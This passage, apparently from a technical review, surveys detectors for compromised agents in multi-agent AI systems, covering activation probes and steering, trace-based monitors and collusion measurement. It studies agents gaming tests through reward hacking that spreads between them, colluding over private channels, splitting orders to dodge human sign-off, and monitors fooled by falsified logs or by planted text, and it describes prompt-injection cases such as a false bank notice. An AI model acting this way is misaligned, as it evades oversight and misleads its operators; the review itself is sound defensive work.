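| School mathematics | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 81.3% |
| HotPotQA, exact answer | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |

When Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but isolated the flagged agents instead of steering them, completion on HotPotQA fell from 0.98 to 0.68. This is strong evidence that the steering repair worked on these tasks.

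AcMAS's detection accuracy stayed above 97% in teams of 8 to 80 agents and with four models. Its F1 stayed above 0.90 with half of the agents compromised. Detectors that compare teammates with each other perform poorly when that many are compromised, but AcMAS uses a reference made before the attack. Scoring a response took about 3 milliseconds, or 0.2% of the time the model needed to write it. Each repair added 12%.

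The false positive rate was between 4% and 7%. At a million steps a day, a rate of 5% would mean about 50,000 false alerts a day, and AcMAS would steer a healthy agent each time. The near-normal accuracy in the tests suggests that steering healthy agents does little harm to quiz answers, but it may do more harm when an agent is handling a payment.

### What the operator has to supply

AcMAS needs access to the model's activations. A company that uses a closed model through an API doesn't have this access, although the model's provider does. Xu and colleagues argue that many companies already run open-weight models on their own machines to handle private data, and that AcMAS can protect agents that run on those models.

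Each model also needs its own prototype, because the numbers in one model's vectors have no fixed relation to those in another's. If the purchasing team's buyer and researcher ran on different models, the company would need two prototypes and would have to collect new clean runs if it replaced either model. All the agents in each tested team shared one model.

Relatively few clean runs are enough. F1 rose sharply between 5 and 20 runs and leveled off around 50. But the operator must know that the runs are clean. If the false account number was already in the shared memory when the company recorded the runs, the prototype would treat its effects as normal.

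Examples of real attacks are harder to collect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers trained on activations. With only one to ten positive examples, probes generally did better when trained with hundreds or thousands of negative examples than with an equal number. They tested the probes on detecting spam and dishonest answers, and caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model.

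A change of task caused AcMAS's worst failure. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 clean runs on common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools. It flagged every honest agent. Adding clean runs from the new task eventually fixed this:

| Clean tool-use runs added to the original 100 | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 150 | 70% | 0.58 |
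| 200 | 16% | 0.86 |
| 300 | 7% | 0.92 |

Discarding the old prototype is quicker, since a new one needs only 50 to 100 runs, but the operator has to notice that the work has changed. If the purchasing team switched from ordering chairs to a year-end audit, a fixed prototype might flag every agent on the first morning, and AcMAS would start steering them back toward ordering chairs. AcMAS failed when the kind of task changed, but it can handle some variety, since it scored 0.93 on HotPotQA with five specialist agents working at their own pace.

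### Receiving an instruction and following it

A compromised agent has usually read text that uncompromised agents have not, so a detector can score well by recognizing that text, whether or not the agent acts on it. In one of Xu and colleagues' memory attacks, the compromised agents also had a different system prompt, which told them to convince the other agents of their answer.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, separated the two possibilities. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a case and vote between two options. Some members receive a private briefing to push the option that the evidence does not support. In other runs, members receive the same briefing plus a note that they have decided not to go along with it. AcMAS's code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the paper, with a prototype from 100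 normal messages. It flagged:

| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Told to collude | 88% |
| Given the same briefing, but refusing | 85% |
| Privately asked to compare notes and judge honestly | 76% |
| Given no private briefing | 19% |

The rebuilt detector mostly detected that an agent had received a special instruction. On the purchasing team, a buyer that read the false bank notice and ignored it could look almost the same to the detector as one that obeyed. A legitimate note from the finance department might also trigger an alert. Such a detector could still warn the company that an agent has encountered something unusual, but it would not identify which agents are compromised.

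Mohsin and Rahman tested only the detection step, on one model and on a kind of misbehavior that AcMAS was not designed for, so the original system may do better on the attacks it was designed to detect. But Xu and colleagues' tests don't include agents that read an attack and resist it, so their high F1 scores don't show whether AcMAS can distinguish those agents from compromised ones.

Activations seem to contain more than a record of the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue the bad option, so that the goal was in the model's weights and no prompt mentioned it. A probe trained on agents that had been instructed to pursue the bad option distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995. This matters for detecting uninstructed misbehaviour, because there is no planted text to find. However, at the threshold set on the earlier data, the probe raised false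 alarms on 21% to 28% of honest groups.

### Shortcuts in other activation detectors

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in detectors of harmful requests. Like AcMAS, these detectors used the final layer's vector for the last token, but they took it from the prompt instead of the response. Their accuracy was above 98% on requests from the collections used in training, but it often collapsed on new collections. One detector went from 99.4% to catching none of the harmful requests. The detectors had learned typical phrasing. When harmful requests were made harmless with similar wording, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to a question about making bread, the detectors still classified most of them as malicious. Rewording the harmless versions mostly fixed the errors.

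Probes trained to detect prompt injection can also learn to recognize the stage of a conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes on six open models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. A simple classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, because injections arrived at predictable points and made the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath then tested the ordinary probes at the same points in the same tasks without the injections, and the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases.

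The remedy was to add such matched cases to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks. In applications the probes had seen in training, this cut false alarms from 80% to 17% on the matched cases and from 98% to 11% on the harmless notices. AcMAS's moving prototype may provide some of the same protection because, unlike the fixed prototype, it draws on agents at a similar stage of the discussion.

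Deception detectors also do worse in new settings. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUC of 1.00 on familiar data, but the best probe reached only 0.72 on new data. Most did well on one new test where the system prompt distinguished honest from deceptive cases, as it had in training. They did much worse on role-playing tests where the deception was in the answer itself.

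Despite these weaknesses, Google uses probes in commercial products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Earlier designs failed on long prompts, so the team developed new ones. It also used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Neither change helped much against attackers who adapt to the detector. An AcMAS alert could trigger a similar second check before any steering. Anthropic also uses probes, but says that such defenses only influence what an agent tends to do, and relies on strict access limits to block actions outright.

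*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that hijacked agents can be detected more reliably from activations read when the agent fills in a tool's input than when it names the tool. A monitor can read activations at either point before the tool runs. AcMAS reads them at the end of the response, so the purchasing software would have to hold each payment until the score arrived.

### A repaired activation and a repaired agent

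Steering lowers an agent's score almost by definition, because it moves the agent's activation vector toward the point from which AcMAS measures. The agent's behavior, not a lower score after the repair, is therefore the only evidence that it has recovered.

The prototype, an average of normal vectors, also contains no facts about the task. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a team has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A false memory tells the retrieval agent that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. After steering, the agent gives the correct birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the team answers South Africa. The model probably learned the birthplace in training. But if the only bank account number for a supplier in the buyer's memory is the attacker's, steering can't produce the real one.

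Steering can work well when the correction contains the right information. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. A probe identified the likely answer from the model's activations, and the system steered the model toward that answer only when the model's output differed from it. Accuracy rose on all eight models tested, but this was a narrow kind of error, and the correct answer was in the prompt.

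Detection and repair can also succeed or fail independently. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) trained a probe on openly malicious command-line sessions, and it did not reliably recognize agents that had read a prompt injection. Steering along the direction the probe had learned still made those agents ignore the injected instruction, refuse it or return to their task. Mohsin and Rahman removed their probe's direction from the activations of colluding agents, and the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. The probe still flagged every edited run, so an operator relying on it would have concluded that the repair had done nothing.

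Steering can also have side effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward traits such as openness or agreeing with the user, then tried to get them to answer harmful requests. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of these attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. In all but the smallest model, the effect depended closely on whether the steering pushed with or against the direction the model uses to refuse requests. Removing the overlap with that direction reduced the effect, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents another way to remove the harmful part of a steering vector. AcMAS may avoid the problem because it steers toward normal activations instead of a trait, but a company should test whether its steered agents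 still refuse what they should.

Even a successful repair fixes only the response that the model regenerates. The planted notice stays in the agent's context, so the next response may need the same correction. As with isolation, the company still has to clean the shared memory and deal with any payment already made.

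## Detectors that read agent logs in deployed systems

A company that uses language models through an API can't read their activations, but it can record what its agents do and run a detector on that record, called a trace. The detector can find problems that span several agents, which a check on any single response would miss.

### What a useful trace contains

For each event, a useful trace records:

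- the agent that acted
- the parent task, meaning the job that the event belongs to
- any message, with its sender and recipient
- any tool call
- the arguments of the call, such as the amount and account number of a payment
- the result
- the time

A detector needs the parent task to separate two orders that run at the same time, the arguments to distinguish a payment to a stranger from any other payment, and the result to distinguish an attempted payment from a completed one.

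Suppose the purchasing team's researcher may update a supplier's bank details, as long as the reviewer checks the order before the buyer pays. The trace for one task has six lines:

| Time | Agent | Message or tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Planner | Message to buyer | "Order forty chairs from Supplier A" | Delivered |
| 10:04 | Buyer | create_order | Order 881, Supplier A, $9,600 | Saved |
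| 10:06 | Reviewer | approve_order | Order 881 | Approved |
| 10:09 | Researcher | read_page | Supplier A's payment page | Page text |
| 10:10 | Researcher | update_supplier | Supplier A, account ending 5518 | Saved |
| 10:12 | Buyer | pay | Order 881, $9,600, account ending 5518 | Sent |

Each line shows ordinary work for that agent. If the researcher's two lines had come before the approval, the same six lines would describe a normal purchase in which the reviewer checked the new account. Instead, the account changed after the check, so the buyer paid an account the reviewer had never seen. The supplier may really have changed banks, but the company should investigate either way.

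It is harder to say which step was at fault. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, discuss a formal definition. Let σ be the trace, let *f*(σ) be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *g*(σ, *i*) be the trace with step *i* corrected. Step *i* is anomalous if:

*f*(σ) = 0 and *f*(*g*(σ, *i*)) = 1

Several steps can meet the definition. In the example, correcting the researcher's update would have prevented the wrong payment, but so would having the buyer send the order back to the reviewer. Applying the definition also requires knowing that the task failed, and this trace ends with "Sent" and looks like a success. The survey calls the definition limited partly because agents can complete a task and still get it wrong.

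### SentinelAgent and suspicious paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step detector that looks for harmful sequences directly. It turns the trace into an execution graph whose nodes are both agents and tools, whereas the message-graph detectors use only agents as nodes. Each edge is a message or tool call with its content and time.

1. Before the agents start, it maps the connections that the system's design allows. A language model proposes normal and suspicious behavior for each role, and security staff correct the list and add attack paths, which are sequences of steps that could do harm together.
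2. While the agents work, a monitoring program adds each event to the graph.
3. The detector checks single nodes. A record-keeper that calls the payment tool has left its role, for example.
4. It checks edges for planted instructions and unauthorized changes.
5. It compares whole paths with the library of attack paths. If one matches, it checks the nodes and edges along that path again, with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

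Ordinary code checks permissions, and language models judge the text. The purchasing company could add the path "approval, change of account, payment" to the library, which would catch the six lines regardless of how the supplier's page worded its notice. But someone has to think of that path in advance, which is a long-standing weakness of signature-based detection. He et al. considered flagging every path outside the list of normal ones but decided this would raise too many false alarms.

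The detector was tested on two systems. The first was an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming mail and another can reply automatically. A malicious email disguised as a routine HR notice asked the recipient to reply and forward it, and the assistant sent the email's harmful link to another person. Another email, from a stranger, asked what the user was doing at that moment. The assistant checked the calendar and told the stranger about a dinner with the user's wife.

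SentinelAgent detected both attacks. Each followed the same path as a legitimate automatic reply, so the path could not distinguish them from normal work. The useful evidence was in the content and arguments, such as the recipient's address. A path check helps most when harmless jobs rarely take the suspicious path.

The other system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. In one recorded run, a text file contained the claim that it could be read only by executing it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this could be unsafe and asked the user to confirm. The user did, and the program uploaded a settings file to an outside server. He et al. report that SentinelAgent traced an attack of this kind from the original request, through the coordinating agent's mistake, to the unsafe code.

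Both cases show that the design can detect an attack and explain how it unfolded, but He and colleagues created the attack traces themselves and report no recall or false positive rate. The overseer can also intervene, for instance by rewriting a message or isolating a suspicious path, and two successful detections are weak grounds for giving it that power over a team of agents that makes payments.

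### LumiMAS and the shape of a normal run

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) learns what normal runs look like instead of relying on a list of attacks. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, as well as every language-model call, tool use and error. A small detector scores the log. If the score is high, one language-model agent classifies the problem and another looks for its source.

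The detector consists of three autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. As in SAIGuard, they train on normal runs, and a large reconstruction error is the warning sign. The first receives 35 numbers for each agent's run, including its duration, token use, failed tool calls and repeated actions. The second receives a vector for each text the language model produced. Both process the log as a sequence, so the order of events can affect the score. The third combines the compressed versions from the other two.

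The score is the average squared difference between the input *x* and the rebuilt version *x*′:

error = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

Suppose the detector receives the duration, token use and tool calls of each of the researcher's runs, as multiples of their usual levels. If it rebuilds a normal run of (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) as (1, 1, 1), the mean squared error is about 0.007. If a malicious page sends the researcher from link to link, the run might be (5, 4, 6). Because the detector was not trained on such runs, it might rebuild this one as (2, 2, 2), for an error of about 9.7.

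Solomon and colleagues trained the detector on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, including a trip planner and a team that analyzes home inspections. They set the threshold using 100 normal and 100 faulty logs, so an operator needs some examples of failures. The test set was the same size. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to judge each agent's input and output.

| Problem | Accuracy: LumiMAS | Accuracy: GPT-4o judge | False positive rate: LumiMAS | False positive rate: GPT-4o judge |
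|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented or unsupported content) | 77% | 57% | 12% | 6% |
| Bias | 66% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 80% | 71% | 24% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 55% | 6% | 87% |
| Poisoned memory | 48% | 80% | 65% | 30% |

The row for user requests averages three different attacks. With each attack counted separately, LumiMAS was right 75% of the time and the judge 71%. They differed more in speed and token use. LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds per decision and used no tokens, while the judge took 8.4 seconds and used about 4,000. A judge that could also search the web was right 72% of the time and took about 17 seconds.

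The 0.057 seconds covers only scoring the data, so "real time" may be misleading. Some of the 35 numbers, such as an agent's total running time, exist only after the agent has finished, and by then the agent may have sent a payment.

Results also differed widely between the two best-known routes to a wrong payment, web pages and poisoned memory. The web-page attack lured agents into following one link after another, which clearly raised the number of steps and tokens. LogBERT, an older detector that used only the sequence of event types, reached 96% on this attack. A notice about a new bank account would not cause this repeated link-following. Poisoned memory more closely resembles the purchasing team's false account number, and on that attack the combined detector did no better than guessing. Its text-only autoencoder reached 72%, so combining the evidence made the result worse.

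False alarms would be the main obstacle in practice. LumiMAS's average false positive rate was 27%. If a system ran 10,000 jobs a day and two were compromised, that rate would produce about 2,700 false alerts and one or two correct ones. LumiMAS's classification agent can dismiss an alert as benign, which cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. But a language model would have to check every alert, and more than 1,000 false alerts a day would remain.

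The classification agent also tended to label attacks as hallucinations. A company misled by such a label might restart its buyer agent and leave the attacker's note in the shared memory. The agent that looks for the source was better than the judges at tracing attacks, but slightly worse at tracing bias and hallucinations.

Changes to the monitored system can also make a detector less accurate. When Solomon and colleagues reworded one agent's description in the trip planner, the false positive rate rose only from 25% to 27%, but it rose to 89% when they gave the agents a new weather tool. AcMAS had a similar problem when its agents changed tasks. Retraining LumiMAS takes under five minutes on a graphics processor, but the operator first has to collect clean runs that use the new tool.

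### Google's layered detector

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which entered private preview in September 2026, also relies on a low-compute detector to decide what a language model should read. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists three layers.

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A reasoning model examines those sessions, reaches a verdict and explains it in plain language.
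3. A more detailed analysis goes through individual tool calls, their arguments and the state of the agent.

*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent with a tool for listing inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the entire catalog. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the session is unusual. It could be a stock check or somebody copying the company's data, and statistics alone can't distinguish the two.

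The default detectors cover five kinds of problem. The first four come from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security.

| Default detector | What Google designed it to find |
|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Dangerous combinations of tools, manipulated arguments, indirect prompt injection |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Forged identities, confused deputies, misuse of delegated authority |
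| Cascading failures | Endless loops, repeated retries, faults that spread between agents |
| Rogue agents | Agents that abandon their role or bypass safeguards |
| Resource exhaustion | Excessive use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth |

Each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. The system sends the finding to Security Command Center, which Google Cloud's *View security and audit findings* describes as the company's central service for reporting vulnerabilities and threats. Security staff can then compare an agent's odd behavior with other alerts from the same cloud systems.

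Agent Anomaly Detection reports problems but does not block them. It analyzes the logs outside the live workflow, so the agents don't wait for it. A detector for wasteful token use, which Google added in December, runs about two minutes behind the conversation, according to *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026). With the same delay, an alert about the buyer's 10:12 payment would arrive at about 10:14.

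Google offers blocking as a separate product. A language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with the company's written rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). If the call fails either comparison, the software replaces it with a denial message, so the call never runs. Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period without enforcement. The product doesn't check streamed responses.

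In Google's published test on simulated reviews of legal documents, adding the token detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. It is unclear from this result how many false alarms there were before the detector was added. The test concerned wasted text, so it is not evidence that the other detectors can find a hijacked agent. For those detectors, the table above gives the vendor's description of their purpose, not measurements of their performance.

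### What layers save and what they miss

The arithmetic shows why vendors might prefer this design. Suppose the cheap layer flags 80% of malicious sessions and 5% of harmless ones, and the language model then confirms 90% of the malicious sessions and 10% of the harmless ones that it reads. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two layers make independent mistakes. For 10,000 sessions with two malicious ones:

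| | Language model reads everything | Language model reads flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions it reads | 10,000 | about 500 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Malicious sessions caught | 90% | 72% |

The layered version costs about a twentieth as much to run and raises a twentieth as many false alerts. But the language model never reads the sessions that the statistical layer discards, so it can't correct that layer's misses. The statistical layer would probably miss the purchasing trace because it has only six events, one payment of a normal size and no errors, even if a language model would have flagged the late change of account. A company could catch this case with a fixed rule that stops any payment if the account has changed since approval.

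The three systems compare as follows:

| | SentinelAgent | LumiMAS | Agent Anomaly Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Designed to run alongside the agents | 0.057 seconds to score a log | About two minutes behind, for the token detector |
| Main costs | Language-model checks and experts' time to define attack paths | Clean runs for training, then tokens only for flagged logs | A language model for flagged sessions |
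| Explanation | The path from the attack's entry point to the harm | The type of problem and the agent that introduced it | The severity, the reason and suggested fixes |
| Response | Alerts, with the option to intervene | Alerts | Reports only |
| Evidence | Demonstration on two systems | Measured results on seven kinds of failure | Vendor's description and one vendor test |

LumiMAS has the least favorable results of the three systems but the most informative evidence, because a company can use its published error rates to estimate how many alerts its staff would have to read. Neither of the other systems provides enough figures for that calculation.

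### Missing and altered logs

A detector that relies on traces can't assess an agent that leaves none. Google's system does not discover agents that lack the required logging, so they never appear on its list. It can also list an agent as "monitored" before anyone has turned on log analysis for it. An empty findings page may therefore mean either that nothing happened or that an agent wasn't being checked. A company using the system needs its own inventory of agents to tell which.

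An intruder can also falsify the logs. If an intruder deletes the 10:10 line from the purchasing trace, the remaining five lines show an approved order and a payment, and the detector lacks the event that made the sequence suspicious. SentinelAgent offers no protection in this case because its design assumes that attackers have not compromised the logging system or the overseer.

One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting the 10:10 line breaks the link to the 10:12 line. The company must keep the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, or the intruder could recalculate the whole chain. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the logging program never recorded.

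Independent records, such as the bank's or a host monitor's, help fill such gaps. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* includes a detector for commands that search for passwords and private keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google's host-level tools also look for connections to known malicious addresses. These detectors would reveal a stolen key but probably not the wrong payee, because the buyer used its normal payment tool.

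### An overseer that reads the suspect's own words

A language-model overseer has to read text that the suspected agent wrote. If the buyer writes "the reviewer confirmed the new account by phone", the overseer may accept this as fact. The buyer could have copied the statement from the attacker's page without intending to deceive, perhaps along with instructions for the overseer. He et al. acknowledge that their overseer can be inconsistent and vulnerable to hostile input, although they treat it as trustworthy in their threat model.

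The overseer can also fail without an attacker. In one of Solomon and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o flagged 87% of the normal logs. An overseer that uses the same model as the buyer may also be misled by the same false notice.

It helps to use ordinary code instead of the overseer for any question that code can answer. Code can compare the time of the approval with the time of the account change, and no explanation from the buyer will alter the result. The overseer can then work on questions that need judgment, such as whether an unusual supplier fits the request. It should receive tool results directly from the system that ran the tools, so that the buyer can't invent an approval. The overseer still isn't safe, because a genuine tool result can be a web page full of planted text.

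### The privacy cost of full traces

The logs that are most useful for detection are also the most sensitive. Google's anomaly detector, for example, requires the log to include full prompts and responses. The purchasing team's log would hold employees' requests, suppliers' bank details and perhaps a note that somebody needs a special chair for a medical condition. Anyone with access to the log, including an intruder who steals it, can read all of this.

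Other monitoring uses less data. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *AI가 무슨 답 했고 얼마 썼나"⋯구글, 에이전트 운영 기록 남긴다*, reports that the default metrics in Google's newer monitoring for its data-analysis services include the number of requests, delays and token use, but not prompts, answers or the model's reasoning. Customers can turn on full conversation logs for individual agents.

LumiMAS gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a company loses by keeping only numbers. Its autoencoder for the 35 operational measurements was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the combined version, and its false positive rate was 38% instead of 27%. Some of those measurements, such as the length of an answer, come from the text, but the software could calculate them and then discard the text. On poisoned memory, the autoencoder for the measurements was right only 52% of the time, close to guessing,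 because an agent takes about as long to read a false account number as a real one.

Partial logging has a similar drawback. The Google service that 최 describes does not log data that the customer has masked or restricted to certain users, even when full logging is on. If the purchasing company restricted its suppliers' bank details, the log could omit the account number that the reviewer never checked.

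## Groups of agents that misbehave together

Detectors such as BlindGuard search a team for the agent that differs from the rest. They can fail completely when many agents misbehave at once, and more detailed logs may not help if each agent's log looks ordinary by itself. Suppose a company has ten buyer agents and requires a human signature on any order above $5,000. The agents could cause trouble as a group in at least three ways.

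- Misbehavior can spread by contagion. One buyer splits a $9,600 order in two to avoid the signature. Both halves go through, and other buyers that read the order history start splitting orders too.
- Agents can collude deliberately. Two buyers agree in private messages to split their orders and to hide this from the reviewer.
- Harm can arise from individually acceptable actions. Each buyer places a $4,000 order, which the rules allow, and together they spend $40,000 from a budget of $25,000.

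An investigator can look for the copied violation in the first case and the agreement in the second. In the third, the investigator will find only an overspent budget.

### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied its spread between agents in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and predictions before running each one.

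Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labeled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

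These results come from several experiments, all with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, without a team | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

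The 94% and 4% come from live teams, so part of the gap may reflect which problems were easy to cheat on. Vaid also planted records, which removes this problem. A single accepted cheat then raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, from 9% to 86% among GPT-4.1 agents, and from 17% to 58% among GPT-5.6 Terra agents.

The sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. Of the agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. A company could therefore cause an outbreak of cheating by accurately describing its own checks.

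Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that rejection removes only the permission.

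The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When the record for the new problem was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore remove most of the effect, provided the cheat isn't still in the shared record.

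Some models copy cheats more readily than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52% of cases after seeing three examples and 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Some of the weaker models also rarely copied it, perhaps because they couldn't get the cheat to work.

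### Contagion or a common cause

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and nothing was labeled "accepted". The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

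This gap is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because neighbors can share a reason to cheat without copying each other. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had no cheat to copy, compared with 2 of 314 agents that saw an empty record. A similar doubt applies to the message board that OpenAI's agents shared in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

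An investigator can learn more by checking what each agent read before it misbehaved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents browsing the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there. Removing the first cheater would not have removed those proofs. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating sometimes continued down a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. In some chains, the code came with increasingly persuasive justifications.

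### When the honest agent is the outlier

Contagion is particularly bad for a detector that compares each agent with its peers. Suppose the detector scores the behavior of ten agents, with honest agents scoring 1 and deviant ones 9, and flags any agent whose score is more than 5 points from the team's median.

| Deviant agents | Team median | Honest agents' distance | Deviant agents' distance | Agents flagged |
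|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | The deviant |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | The four deviants |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | The four honest agents |
| 10 | 9 | No honest agents | 0 | None |

Once more than half of the agents in a team are misbehaving, the median reflects the misbehavior. This could happen in a single round. If one of ten agents cheats, the check accepts the cheat, and the other nine copy it at Vaid's rate of 94%, nine or ten agents will be cheating in the next round. A detector that compares each agent with the median would have correctly flagged the first cheater, but it would now flag any agent that is still honest.

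Isolating that agent would also remove a useful defense. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. After one warning in the team chat, 12 agents cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did.

A larger population only raises the number of colluders needed to undermine detection. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) simulated rings of colluding reviewers at a large conference. Detection stayed stable until there were ten rings of 150 members each, at which point the colluders' behavior set the baseline and no longer stood out.

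A score with a fixed meaning avoids the reversal. If the operator has decided in advance that high scores are bad, a detector can look for the group *C* whose scores are furthest above everyone else's, as one of Mohsin and Rahman's detectors does:

*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score of the rest) / √(1/size of *C* + 1/size of the rest)

If six agents score 9 and four score 1, the six deviants form the most suspicious group, with *S* = 8 / √(1/6 + 1/4), or about 12.4. The formula can be used without knowing how many agents are colluding. But if all ten score 9, *S* is zero for every possible group, so even this method needs some honest agents for comparison.

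### Measuring collusion in Colosseum

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, present a test environment for deliberate collusion, in which some of the agents coordinate against the team's shared objective while appearing to cooperate. The agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or manage hospital patients and supplies. The environment can score every possible choice, so it can calculate each agent's regret, which is how much better the agent could have done by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Then:

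coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If two suspected colluders have regrets of 0 and 1 and two other agents have regrets of 3 and 4, the coalition advantage is the difference between the two pairs' average regrets, 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. A language model separately rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Using both measures matters because agents may plan to collude and fail, or gain an advantage without discussing it.

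In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The control runs used the same tasks and prompts without the channel. Across 19 models, the channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 points. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so this gain was not reliable. GPT-4.1 mini did show a reliable gain in a larger follow-up, but Nakamura and colleagues had chosen that model because its earlier result was high.

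Even the rise in the ratings is hard to interpret. In one example from a private channel, an agent claims a poster task and suggests its partner take something else so they don't duplicate work. Many managers would call this good teamwork. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

Colosseum is better suited to testing models before deployment than to catching colluders afterward. It requires the auditor to know who is in the coalition and to calculate what each agent should have done, and a company investigating its ten buyers may be unable to do either.

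### Signals that don't require a confession

Ahamed, Karanja and colleagues, in *Collusion Detection in Multi Agent Systems*, are using Colosseum to develop a detector that doesn't need to know the coalition. This student project calculates four kinds of signals and gives them to a language model to assess. The project's abstract reports no results yet. Each signal also has innocent explanations:

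| Signal | How it could indicate collusion | Innocent explanation |
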